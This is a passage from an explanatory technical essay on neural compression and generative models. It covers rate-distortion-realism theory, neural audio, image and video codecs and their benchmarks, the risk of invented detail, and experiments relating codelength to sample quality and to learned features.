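A decoder that ignores the message and outputs random photographs has perfect realism but very high distortion, while one that always outputs the average has lower distortion but poor realism. Blau and Michaeli prove that, under mild conditions, requiring perfect realism raises the necessary rate for at least some levels of distortion. This holds for nearly any distortion measure, so choosing a better one does not remove the conflict. They also trained small codecs on the MNIST digits and found that the conflict was most severe at low rates.

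The coin shows how much realism can increase the error. Write heads as 1 and tails as 0, and suppose that the decoder receives no bits. It gets the lowest average squared error, 0.1875, by outputting 0.75 every time, which is not a possible toss. If it instead tosses its own coin with the same bias, its output is perfectly realistic, but the average squared error doubles to 0.375.

The same argument works at any rate. Among the originals compatible with a message, let the decoder draw one at random with the correct probability. The true original and the drawn one are then two independent picks from the same set of candidates. Each differs from the average by a squared error of V, so they differ from each other by 2V on average. Perfect realism therefore never requires more than twice the smallest possible squared error at the same rate:

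R(D, 0) ≤ R(D/2, ∞).

Realism can add less error if the encoder and decoder share random bits, for example from two pseudorandom generators with the same seed. The encoder can then predict the decoder's random choices and take them into account. Chen and Khisti's formulas give the following squared errors for a Gaussian source, as multiples of its variance. Realism here applies to whole sequences, not just to single samples.

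| Bits per sample | Smallest error | Perfect realism, no shared random bits | Perfect realism, unlimited shared random bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.586 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.268 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0635 |

Requiring a decoder's output to have the same distribution as the source always doubles the lowest achievable mean squared error at a given bit rate, unless the encoder and decoder share random bits. If they do, the error for a Gaussian source rises by only 7% at one bit per sample. Practical codecs do not reach these limits, and Yang and Mandt describe designing codecs that use shared randomness as still largely an art.

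Without shared randomness, the encoder that minimizes squared error is optimal for every tradeoff between accuracy and realism, so only the decoder has to change. It can output the average of the possible originals, one of them drawn at random, or a mix of the two. In principle, a viewer could open the same file as an accurate but blurred version or as a sharp version with invented texture.

When the decoder receives zero bits of message, a perfectly realistic decoder is a generative model that runs on random bits. At very low rates, the message only steers such a model. Text+Sketch, a codec that Yang and Mandt review, sends a caption and a rough map of the edges, and a pretrained text-to-image model generates the rest. With the caption alone, objects in the reconstruction appeared in different places than in the original.

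### Neural audio codecs

Audio codecs follow the same plan, but usually replace rounding with vector quantization. The encoder and decoder share a numbered list of vectors, called a codebook. For each frame of sound, the encoder sends the number of the closest vector in the codebook.

Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues (2021) explain in *SoundStream* why a single codebook is impractical. Their encoder turns every 320 samples into one frame, so a second of sound at 24,000 samples per second becomes 75 frames. At 6 kbit/s, each frame gets 80 bits. A single codebook would need 2^80 entries, or about 10^24, to cover every 80-bit number.

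SoundStream uses residual vector quantization. The first codebook gives a rough approximation of the frame, the second approximates the error that remains, the third approximates the error after that, and so on. To see how this works with a single number, take 6.7. If the first codebook contains multiples of 5, it supplies 5, which leaves 1.7. A second codebook of whole numbers from −2 to 2 supplies 2, which leaves −0.3. A third with steps of 0.25 supplies −0.25, and the decoder adds the three entries to get 6.75. With eight codebooks of 1,024 vectors, each choice takes 10 bits, and the rate is

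75 frames × 8 codebooks × 10 bits = 6,000 bits per second.

The codec stores only 8,192 vectors, which can be combined in 2^80 ways. Zeghidour and colleagues also trained the codec with a randomly chosen number of codebooks for each example, so one model could work at any rate from 3 to 18 kbit/s by leaving out the later codebooks.

Training adds an adversarial loss to make the output realistic. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell decoded sound from real recordings, and the codec learns to produce sound that the discriminator classifies as real. In listening tests, SoundStream at 3 kbit/s beat the conventional codec Opus at 12 kbit/s.

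EnCodec, described in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022), uses the same kind of quantization at 1.5 to 24 kbit/s. Défossez and colleagues also trained a small Transformer to predict each frame's codebook numbers from earlier frames, and used its predictions to compress the numbers with arithmetic coding. This saved up to 40% more without changing the sound, so the codebook numbers were still quite predictable. They rounded the Transformer's probabilities to six decimal places to make mismatches between encoder and decoder less likely.

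### Speech and music from codec tokens

If a language model can predict codebook numbers well enough to compress them, it can also generate new ones, which the codec's decoder turns into sound. Pascual (2024) credits *AudioLM* (2022) as the first to treat audio generation as language modelling in this way, in *Masked Generative Video-to-Audio Transformers with Enhanced Synchronicity*. *AudioLM* uses two kinds of token. Acoustic tokens, from SoundStream, contain what the decoder needs to produce good sound. Semantic tokens, from w2v-BERT, a network trained on unlabelled speech, keep the output coherent over longer stretches. The model generates the semantic tokens first, then acoustic tokens to match them.

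Codec tokens make the sequences much shorter. At the 16,000 samples per second used in *AudioLM*, thirty seconds of sound contain 480,000 samples. *SoundStorm* (2023) uses 50 frames per second and 12 codebooks, so thirty seconds take 18,000 tokens. The model fills in many tokens at once, so it produces them all in 27 passes through the network. The music generators MusicLM and MusicGen also predict acoustic tokens, according to *Textless Streaming Speech-to-Speech Translation using Semantic Speech Tokens* (2024). *AURA* (2026) calls codec tokens a widely adopted representation for generating audio.

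Later codecs were designed with generation in mind. One of them, Mimi, encodes audio at 12.5 frames per second with eight codebooks. According to *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (2026), training aligns the first codebook with the features of a network similar to those used for speech recognition, so that it carries semantic information, and the other seven capture acoustic detail. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes Moshi, a spoken-dialogue model with 7 billion parameters that generates Mimi tokens directly. The tokens take 11 bits each, or 1.1 kbit/s in total, and Moshi can reply within about 200 milliseconds.

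Mimi's alignment step suggests that the link between compression and understanding is not simple. The step brings in features from another network because tokens chosen for faithful sound were not the best ones for modelling what people say. Training a codec only to reproduce sound does not reward it for separating words from the speaker's voice.

### Two-stage generators for images and video

Many image and video generators have two stages. First, an autoencoder learns a compact code for pictures. Then a second, much larger model learns the distribution of these codes, or latents. To generate a picture, the second model produces a new code and the autoencoder's decoder turns it into pixels. The second model corresponds to the probability model that predicts the latents in a learned codec. A two-stage generator is therefore built like a lossy codec with an unusually powerful probability model,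 although it may never be used to compress files.

In latent diffusion models, the second stage is a diffusion model. For video, *Ultra-Fast Neural Video Compression* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders that typically reduce the height and width of each frame eightfold and the number of frames fourfold. Each position in the code stands for 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 pixels, so the second stage takes much less computation to train and run.

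Splitting the work between two stages also changes what the large model learns. The first stage removes fine detail that is hard to predict and matters little to viewers, so more of the second stage's capacity is left for larger structures. This is consistent with the earlier estimate that images contain more learnable structure per token when a learned code replaces the raw pixels. But the autoencoder limits the quality of the result. For example, if its code is too coarse to record small print, the second stage cannot learn to generate small print.

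### Codecs built on diffusion models

Yang and Mandt divide diffusion codecs by whether they use shared random bits. HFD doesn't use them. It sends a blurred reconstruction made by an ordinary learned codec, and a diffusion model trained on pairs of blurred and original images adds the missing detail. This closely follows the theoretical recipe, because the first stage minimizes squared error and the second draws a candidate original at random. The receiver can show the blurred version immediately as a preview.

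DiffC needs only an ordinary diffusion model and shared random bits, without a separate encoder. The sender communicates a noisy version of the picture, and the receiver's diffusion model removes the noise. As in requential coding, both sides can generate the same random list of candidates, and the sender transmits only the index of a suitable one. This avoids using bits to specify one particular noisy picture.

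The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of bits, so DiffC sends the information in small portions. A practical version sends about 16 bits at a time, searching about 65,000 candidates for each portion. Each portion makes the picture less noisy, and the receiver can stop at any point and reconstruct an image from what has arrived. If transmission continues to the exact pixels, the code becomes lossless, with the same ideal length as a diffusion model's bits-back code.

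FluxC does this with Flux, a large image generator, without retraining it. Flux learned from mixtures Z = (1 − s)X + sε of a picture X and noise ε, where s runs from 0 to 1. Its task is to predict the difference ε − X from the mixture. Kimishima and Zhou (2026), in *Flux as a Codec*, show that the ideal cost of transmitting the picture down to a noise level t is

(1/ln 2) ∫ (1 − s)/s × (average squared prediction error at s) ds,

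with the integral running from t to 1. Training minimizes the same errors with different weights, so a better-trained generator usually gives a shorter code. The factor (1 − s)/s is 1 when the mixture is half noise, but 99 when only 1% is noise. Errors in the last fine details are therefore very expensive, and a lossy codec saves most of its bits by stopping before it reaches them.

The receiver can finish the picture in several ways. A single step with Flux outputs the average of the possible originals, which has a low squared error but looks blurred, while many small steps produce a realistic image. Kimishima and Zhou report that FluxC is competitive with recent neural image codecs and sometimes better. Flux was built to make new pictures, so this is good evidence that what a generator learns is useful for compression.

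A controlled comparison in *CoD-Lite* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026) also found that image codecs improve if they first learn to generate images, but a small network improved much less. The paper compared these codecs with ones trained from scratch. It measured realism by FID, a distance between the statistics of real and reconstructed images, where lower is better. Learning to generate first reduced FID from 23.7 to 15.4 for a network with 700 million parameters, but by only 2.0 points for one with 34 million. The small network did better when it first learned to rebuild images from a learned code of about 1,000 bits instead.

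Jia and colleagues also examined a larger diffusion codec and found that 19 of its 26 layers used information only from nearby parts of the image. The transmitted code already contained the overall layout, so the decoder mainly had to supply local texture. Realistic output from a few bits is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the decoder has learned the structure of whole scenes.

### Bit rates, quality and speed in 2025 and 2026

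Slow decoding was long the main weakness of diffusion codecs, because it can require hundreds of passes through a network. Some codecs built on billion-parameter generators take more than ten seconds per image. CoD-Lite needs one pass through a small network. On an Nvidia A100 processor, it encodes 60 images per second and decodes 42, each 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. It covers rates from 0.0039 to 0.5 bits per pixel, and its files are 85% smaller than those of MS-ILLM, an earlier generative codec, at a similar FID. At the lowest rate, an image of 256 by 256 pixels takes 256 bits, as many as 32 letters of plain text.

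Researchers usually compare video codecs with VTM, the reference software for the H.266 standard. They compare the bits that two codecs need for the same quality, averaged over a range of qualities. *Ultra-Fast Neural Video Compression*, by Li and colleagues, gives the following results for high-definition video on an Nvidia 4090 processor, with VTM in its low-delay mode, which predicts frames only from earlier ones.

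| Codec | Bits saved compared with VTM | Frames encoded per second | Frames decoded per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCVC-FM | 21.3% | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| DCVC-RT | 21.0% | 119 | 105 |
| DCVC-UF, low delay | 9.5% | 314 | 354 |
| DCVC-UF, small | 31.6% | 656 | 453 |
| DCVC-UF, large | 42.2% | 371 | 274 |

The two versions of DCVC-UF with the largest savings encode several frames together, so they have to wait for later frames. When VTM can also use later frames, it saves 33.8% compared with its own low-delay mode. The large DCVC-UF saves only about 13% compared with VTM in that setting, but it is much faster, since VTM takes around 100 seconds to encode one frame. *Real-Time Neural Video Compression with Unified Intra and Inter Coding* (2025) had earlier reported a saving of 35.7% at 65 frames per second for encoding and 46 for decoding.

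Rankings also depend on the test settings. *URVC* (2026) reports savings of 22.4% for its own codec and 18.8% for DCVC-RT. But in *BiCRVC* (2026), which lets VTM use later frames and restarts the video at regular intervals, DCVC-RT needs 16% or 28% more bits than VTM, depending on the interval.

DCVC-UF is relevant to Burfoot's roadside-camera example. Conventional codecs represent motion explicitly, using vectors that record how far each block of pixels has moved. DCVC-UF has no such vectors and instead turns a group of frames into one array of latents and learns the relations between frames. The network may represent motion internally, but its low bit rate is not evidence of whether it does, or in what form.

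For audio, listeners must judge quality, and most tests are small. Jiang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *An Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Speech Codec with Plain-to-Pseudo Synergistic Vector Quantization*, report speech at 0.5 kbit/s that is comparable in quality to rival codecs at 2.0 kbit/s. Their codec sends one set of tokens, and the decoder predicts the rest without using any more bits. *VoCodec* (2026), which can run during a live call, found no significant difference between its codec at 1.1 kbit/s and others at 1.5 kbit/s, though this does not prove that they sound the same. *Entropy-Guided GRVQ for Ultra-Low Bitrate Neural Speech Codec* (2026) reports a 21-point lead over Mimi in a standard listening test, but the test used only eight listeners and eight speech samples.

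The gains are smaller for music. In *HE-NAC* (2026), fifteen audio experts rated a neural codec at 18 kbit/s very close to the conventional HE-AAC at 24 kbit/s. Comparisons can also mislead when the codecs' quality is not exactly matched. *Measurement-Based Bitrate-Energy-Quality Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Decoders* (2026) points out that, in its music tests, the available settings of AAC and Opus produced higher quality than EnCodec's, which made EnCodec's savings look larger than they were.

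### Invented detail

A conventional codec with too few bits produces blocks, smears or muffled sound, so the user can tell that information is missing. Yang and Mandt report that a generative codec's reconstructions, by contrast, can look perfectly realistic yet differ substantially from the original, and that at extremely low bit rates the decoder may generate large structures that were not in the original.

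This could do serious harm in medicine. In a collection of a million scans, 1,000 might show a small lesion, and the code might be too coarse to record whether a lesion is present. A decoder with perfect realism then draws lesions at the correct rate, in one scan out of every thousand, but without regard to which patients have them. About 999 of the 1,000 real lesions disappear, and about as many healthy patients' scans gain a false one. The decoded collection still has the same statistics as the original. The decoder with the smallest squared error would miss the lesions too, but its scans would look blurred, so a doctor might ask for better ones.

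In a legal case, the danger is a sharp but wrong number plate or face where a conventional codec would have left an unreadable smudge. Chen and Khisti explain that in video, if a codec has to make the whole sequence of frames realistic, an error in one frame tends to persist in the following ones. An invented face would then stay the same from frame to frame, which would make it more convincing. If the codec only makes each frame realistic by itself, it can correct such errors, but the frames fit together less well.

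The usual quality measures don't detect these failures. FID compares collections of images, so it doesn't measure whether each reconstruction matches its original. Squared error does, but it also penalizes harmless differences in texture. At 0.01 bits per pixel or less, generative codecs score far worse on squared error than JPEG even when their pictures look much better. Researchers have therefore tried checking whether object-recognition networks find the same objects in the same places before and after compression.

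Codecs can also protect important details by sending edge maps, labels for image regions, or extra bits for the areas viewers are likely to look at, but this helps only with details the designers anticipated. With a codec like HFD, the receiver can also keep the blurred preview and compare it with the finished picture. Any detail in the picture with no trace in the preview came from the model. If someone may later have to rely on a detail that nobody can predict, the original needs a lossless codec or one that guarantees a maximum error for every pixel.

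## Experiments on whether fewer bits mean better samples and better features

For lossless compression, all that matters about an image model is its codelength on new images. People who build generators care more about realistic samples. The claim that compression teaches a system about the world is about whether the network's internal features are useful for other tasks. A model can do well on one of these three measures and badly on another.

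Researchers usually state codelength in bits per dimension, where each colour value of each pixel is one dimension. They judge samples by eye or with a Fréchet distance such as FID. They commonly test features with a linear probe, in which they freeze the trained network, show it labelled images, and train a linear classifier on the activations of one layer. If the classifier can tell cats from dogs, the network must already have largely separated them, even though it was trained without labels.

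### Codelength and sample quality

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed how far codelength and sample quality can diverge. One of its examples is the mixture described earlier, which draws 1% of its samples from a good image model p and 99% from a noise model q. The mixture needs at most 6.64 more bits per image than p alone, whatever the size of the image. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 dimensions. The increase is therefore at most about 0.002 bits per dimension, too small to show up in a table rounded to two decimals. By comparison, two ordinary models can differ by thousands of bits per image.

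Conversely, a model that memorises its training pictures produces realistic samples but compresses new pictures badly, even if it adds a little noise so that no new picture has zero probability. If the noise has an invisible standard deviation of half a brightness level, and a new photograph typically differs from the nearest stored one by 40 levels, the model needs about 4,600 bits for each value, compared with 8 bits uncompressed. Mixing 99% of this memoriser with 1% of a good model gives realistic samples and a codelength at most 6.64 bits per picture longer than the good model's. Almost any model can therefore be made to produce realistic samples with very few extra bits.

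Looking at samples does not reliably show whether a model has copied its training images. A common check is to display each sample beside the most similar training image, but Theis and colleagues found that shifting a picture by only two pixels could change which training image counted as most similar, so a model that stores shifted copies would pass. Estimating codelength from samples is also unreliable. One popular method places a small bell curve around each sample and measures how probable these curves make the test images. Higher scores are supposed to be better, but on the MNIST digits a crude clustering model scored 313 while the true distribution scored 243.

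Short codes guarantee only a little about sample quality. Suppose that real images always pass some test of realism, and that a fraction s of the model's samples pass it. The KL divergence between source and model must then be at least log2(1/s) bits per image. For s = 0.01 this is 6.64 bits, the extra code length of the noise mixture. If a model's code length is within one bit of the entropy, at least half of its samples must pass the test. Guaranteeing that 99% pass requires a model within about 0.015 bits per image. The entropy of photographs is unknown, so nobody can show that a real model is that close.

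Decoding random bits still produces samples from the model, so the exact part of the decoder claim holds. But a model that gives shorter codes than other models does not necessarily produce better samples.

The noise mixture also remains useful for many tasks. It usually draws its samples from q, but conditioning it on real data shifts almost all the weight to p. Suppose p needs 3.5 bits per colour value and q needs 8. Each value of a real image then multiplies the odds in favour of p by 2^4.5, or about 23. The odds start at 1 to 99, and after the three values of a single pixel they are better than 100 to 1. Given the top half of a photograph, the mixture therefore completes the bottom half almost exactly as p would. The same holds for removing noise or predicting a label. Theis and colleagues conclude that a model does not need realistic samples to do well at such tasks.

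In practice, codelength and sample quality can improve together. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which models with higher likelihood, and thus shorter codes, also produced image patches that fooled human observers more often. However, the patches were small, and all the models had been trained to minimize codelength. That objective penalizes a model heavily for leaving out any kind of image but only lightly for adding nonsense. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) instead learn by trying to fool a discriminator network. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) found evidence for the common belief that GANs produce better samples than variational autoencoders but omit more kinds of image.

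### Short codes for unfamiliar images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the expectation that a model gives its shortest codes to images like those it was trained on. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on one collection of images and measured codelengths on another. The collections included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing.

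| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | new CIFAR-10 images | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.39 |
| SVHN | new SVHN images | 2.06 |
| FashionMNIST | new FashionMNIST images | 2.96 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.83 |
| MNIST | new MNIST digits | 1.26 |

The model trained on animals and vehicles used about 3,300 fewer bits to encode a picture of a house number than a new picture of an animal or vehicle. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder showed the same effect, as did Glow when trained on faces or on ImageNet photographs. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not give shorter codes to animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

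This result arises because average codelength depends on the entropy of the source as well as on how well the model fits it. House-number images are mostly smooth areas of one colour, so their entropy is low, and their average codelength can be small even when the model fits them badly. In the table, a model trained on SVHN encodes these images at 2.06 bits per dimension, so the one trained on CIFAR-10 uses at least 0.33 more than necessary, or about 1,000 extra bits per image.

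The biased coin from earlier has the same property. Under a model that gives heads a probability of 3/4, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, with a codelength of 415 bits. But a typical sequence takes about 811 bits, and codelengths more than 60 or 70 bits from that figure are rare. All heads is therefore a very suspicious outcome despite its short code. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test based on this principle, which flags inputs whose likelihoods are unusually high or low. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases, but not all.

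Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blamed the complexity of the input. In one experiment, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they averaged neighbouring pixels of random noise over larger and larger areas. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler, although none of them resembled the training data.

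Their correction subtracts the length L(x) that a standard compressor needs for the same image:

S(x) = log2(1/p(x)) − L(x).

A high score marks an image as unfamiliar. Suppose a standard compressor needs 6 bits per dimension for a typical CIFAR-10 picture and 4 for a house number. Glow's code is then 2.5 bits per dimension shorter than the compressor's for the familiar CIFAR-10 picture but only 1.6 shorter for the house number, so the house number gets the higher score. The score compares a model trained on a particular kind of image with one built for images in general. Serrà and colleagues report that the score matched or beat existing detection methods on a wide range of datasets and models.

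Diffusion models have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity strongly affects the part of the codelength that comes from the least noisy steps, where the model fills in fine detail. A corrected likelihood ratio again performed comparably to the best methods based on generative models.

A short code for a picture is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned what the picture shows. To compare what models have learned, we must measure their codelengths on the same images, and even then most of the bits may encode texture.

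### Scaling up next-pixel prediction

Image GPT, the pixel predictor that Sutskever cited as evidence, was an early attempt by OpenAI in 2020 to learn useful features from pixels with a Transformer. The same network could complete a half-finished picture and supply features for a linear probe. Most researchers switched to methods that need less compute because they work with patches or learned codes, and next-pixel prediction fell far behind.

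Yan, Liang and colleagues returned to the method in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2026, first released in November 2025) to find out how it improves with scale. They trained Transformers on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million varied images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. For each of five fixed amounts of compute per run, they trained seven networks of different sizes or shapes to find the best trade-off between a larger network and more training data. They repeated this at 16 by 16 and 64 by 64 pixels, for 105 training runs in all.

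They did the analysis separately for three goals: the lowest pixel loss, which is codelength; the highest accuracy of a linear probe that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes; and the best quality of completed pictures. For the completions, the network received the top half of a picture and generated the bottom half pixel by pixel. They measured quality by the Fréchet distance between the completed pictures and real images, computed on the features of a separate vision network. At 32 by 32 pixels, the best network size and amount of data grew with the computing budget C as follows.

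| Goal | Best network size | Best amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| lowest pixel loss | C^0.55 | C^0.45 |
| classification | C^0.56 | C^0.44 |
| completing pictures | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |

With 100 times the computation, the loss is lowest for a network 12.6 times as large trained on 7.9 times as much data. The best scaling for classification is almost the same, at 13.2 and 7.6 times. The best completions come from a network only 9.5 times as large trained on 10.5 times as much data. Someone who tuned training for codelength would thus be close to the best setting for features but further from the best one for generated images. Yan and colleagues state that data for generation must grow three to five times faster than for classification. The exponents differ much less than that, but the projected datasets for generation at 32 by 32 pixels are 2.5 to 4 times as large as those for classification.

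Yan and colleagues used these trends to forecast results before training networks with 3.5 × 10^20 operations, five times the previous largest budget. They forecast an accuracy of 46.39% and a Fréchet distance of 244, and the networks reached 46.41% and 240. This is good controlled evidence that, within one family of models, features improve as networks are trained with more compute to encode pixels in fewer bits. It does not isolate codelength as the cause, because the larger runs also had more parameters and data.

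Going from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 pixels clearly improved the completed pictures but helped classification only slightly at the larger budgets. The larger picture has four times as many pixels to encode, and most of the extra bits describe detail that helps little in naming the object. Each pixel also carries little information for training. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters was above 400, compared with about 20 for language models. This fits the earlier epiplexity estimates, in which small images consisted almost entirely of unpredictable detail.

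Extrapolating to 10^24 operations gives the following forecast.

| Resolution | ImageNet accuracy | Fréchet distance of completions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 54.4% | 813 |
| 32 × 32 | 79.0% | 327 |
| 64 × 64 | 84.9% | 93 |

For comparison, shrinking real images to 64 by 64 pixels produces a distance of 49.6 from the originals. The most accurate classifier in this forecast would have about 81 billion parameters and require half a billion training images, so computation is a tighter limit than data. Yan and colleagues expect the approach to become feasible within five years. If computing budgets grow fivefold each year, a budget of 3.5 × 10^20 operations would reach 10^24 in about five years. But the forecast depends on the trends holding at nearly 3,000 times the computation used in any of the tests, and the study used no images larger than 64 by 64 pixels.

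Other methods already reach comparable accuracy with far less computation. Yan and colleagues cite 4.6 × 10^20 operations for MAE and 2.1 × 10^20 for DINO, roughly 2,000 and 5,000 times less than the forecast. DINO learns by matching the features of different views of an image, but MAE predicts the pixels of hidden patches, so predicting pixels cannot by itself explain the inefficiency. Much of it may come from generating every pixel in sequence and assigning a probability to each.

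### Large video generators without task training

Video generators produce a clip from a text instruction and often a first frame. Researchers can therefore test them on tasks they were not trained for, by asking for a clip that contains the answer. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Veo 3. To find the objects in a photograph, for example, they asked for a video in which each object turns a different flat colour.

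They tried 62 tasks, with twelve attempts at each, and judged the clips themselves. Veo 3 succeeded at least some of the time on a wide variety of tasks, including removing blur, showing how objects float, and rolling a burrito. For seven more tasks they measured performance systematically:

- For detecting edges, Veo 3 scored 0.77 in the best of ten attempts, compared with 0.90 for a specialized model. It lost some points by tracing real edges, such as those of leaves, that the human annotators had left out.
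- For outlining objects, it scored 0.74, about the same as Google's image editor Nano Banana (0.73). With a white background instead of a green one, the score fell to 0.66, possibly because green screens are common in video.
- For guiding a dot through a maze of 5 by 5 cells, it found a legal route within ten attempts in 78% of cases. Its predecessor, Veo 2, managed 14%.

Allowing ten attempts raises the score a lot. If all the mazes were equally hard, a chance of about one in seven on each attempt would be enough for a score of 78%. The wording of the prompt also mattered. In a task about completing symmetrical patterns, scores with the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random ones.

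The service also uses a language model to rewrite instructions, so some of the answers may come from that model instead of the video generator. Wiedemer and colleagues suspect this for Sudoku puzzles. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they checked that a language model alone could not reliably solve the tasks from the picture. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) mentions a medical test in which other video generators outlined organs in CT scans and forecast later phases of a scan.

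The training videos may still have contained similar tasks. For *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) therefore invented some tasks from scratch. One task was to swap, invert and shift the colour channels of a picture according to a fixed rule. They gave Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 the rule in words and, in some trials, solved examples as well. With the words alone, the result was about as far from the correct answer as the unaltered picture. Adding one example reduced the error in 31 of 32 ways of presenting the task with still images, and four examples reduced it further in 28.

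Examples that showed only the finished picture helped nearly as much as examples that also showed the original. So much of the benefit probably came from showing the model what kind of output to aim for. But the error kept falling as the number of examples grew, which suggests that the model also learned more of the rule from them.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 on eight tasks. Examples greatly improved performance on three of the four vision tasks (estimating surface orientation, tracking human joints and following an object) but helped less with the fourth, estimating depth. On reasoning tasks, such as mazes and predicting where a ball will roll, the gains were smaller and less consistent, and adding examples sometimes hurt performance because the models blended scenes from several of them. Both models still performed worse than specialized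 ones.

These results show that learning to generate video can produce abilities that nobody trained for directly. They are weaker evidence about codelength, because neither study measured how well its models compress video. Veo 3 may be better than Veo 2 because of its size, its data or other changes in training. One smaller experiment in the same paper does use a model's probabilities. Hochlehnert and colleagues gave Wan 2.1, a generator with public weights, the beginning of a scene and three possible continuations from different camera positions. The continuation to which the model assigned the highest probability was correct 99.5% of the time.

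### Predicting features instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects pixel prediction as a way to learn about the world. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), with LeCun among them, argue that a pixel model has to deal with details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, which nobody can predict and few tasks require. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts features instead. An encoder f turns the visible part x of a video and the hidden part y into lists of numbers, and a predictor g tries to get from one to the other. Training reduces

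distance(g(f(x)), f(y)).

The encoder also produces the target, so it can leave out whatever it cannot predict. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) lists texture and lighting among the details that may be irrelevant for reasoning or action. For surgical video, *OmniRAS* (2026) gives smoke and reflections as examples, and expects the model to focus on how instruments and organs are arranged.

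If the position of each leaf is pure chance, it adds the same number of bits under every good model, so a network can't lower its training loss by devoting capacity to it. Capacity is wasted mainly on detail that is partly predictable. A network can save many bits by refining its model of bark or shadows, and this may save far more than recognizing what is happening in the scene.

Predicting features instead of pixels also has drawbacks. An encoder that outputs the same numbers for every video makes the distance zero and learns nothing, a failure called collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by computing the targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. *OmniRAS* points out that the training loss can also fall while the features get no better, because the target keeps changing, so researchers need probes to measure progress. Codelength, by contrast, is measured on fixed data, so two models can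 be compared on it directly. A JEPA has no decoder and assigns no probabilities to pixels, so it can't restore a video exactly or generate one. It may also discard something important. If a warning light flashes at random for a single frame, neighbouring frames don't help predict it, so training does little to make the encoder represent it.

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video. A classifier trained on its frozen features recognized 77.3% of actions in Something-Something v2, a set of clips where the motion matters more than the objects. A second model learned from fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how actions change the features. It then planned movements that let robot arms in two laboratories pick up and place objects, without any training data from either laboratory.

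Such results do not show that predicting pixels would have worked less well. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by LeCun, provides the closest comparison. It compares three methods trained on the same videos with equal total computation and networks of the same size. VideoMAEv2 fills in hidden pixels, V-JEPA 2 predicts hidden features, and LeVJEPA, the paper's own method, makes the features of cropped and recoloured versions of a clip match those of the full clip. To prevent collapse, LeVJEPA requires the features to follow a bell curve in every direction. The figures are the percentage accuracies of classifiers trained on the frozen features.

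| Method | Objects (ImageNet) | Motion (Something-Something v2) | Actions (Kinetics-400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.4 | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 51.6 | 42.5 | 40.7 |
| LeVJEPA | 61.0 | 40.4 | 44.6 |

LeVJEPA was clearly best at recognizing objects and actions. But the pixel method, VideoMAEv2, was best on motion and beat V-JEPA 2 on two of the three tests, which LeCun's argument would not lead us to expect. LeVJEPA also skips 95% of the patches in each clip, so it can make many more passes through the data with the same compute. Its lead may therefore come as much from these extra passes as from predicting features instead of pixels. VideoMAEv2 only fills in gaps and is not a full probability model, so the table does not compare LeVJEPA with a compressor.

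The same paper offers evidence that a network learns something from video that it does not learn from separate frames. Kuhn and colleagues trained DINOv2, a leading method for still images, on single frames from the same videos with equal computation. It was slightly better than a more briefly trained LeVJEPA at recognizing objects (53.8% to 50.7%) but far worse on motion (16.9% to 30.4%).

Tests of intuitive physics give no clear winner either. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on frozen features to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes. Each scene in the IntPhys2 benchmark has two possible and two impossible clips, and a model scores only if it rates both possible clips above both impossible ones, which random guessing achieves one time in six. With their most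 powerful classifier, the original VideoMAE led with 73.9%, followed by V-JEPA 2 with 66.0%, while the video generator LTX-Video reached 48.4%. On a second benchmark, made of pairs of nearly identical videos, the first V-JEPA scored 95.0%, VideoMAE 91.9% and LTX-Video 83.0%.

The generator's features look weaker here, but with a linear probe LTX-Video had the highest score of all on the paired videos, 50.2%. The ranking therefore depends on which probe is used. Some scores also varied by several points between repeated runs, and the models had different training data, so Punzo and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the training objective. A probe shows only that the features contain the information, and a generator may not use it when it produces a video.

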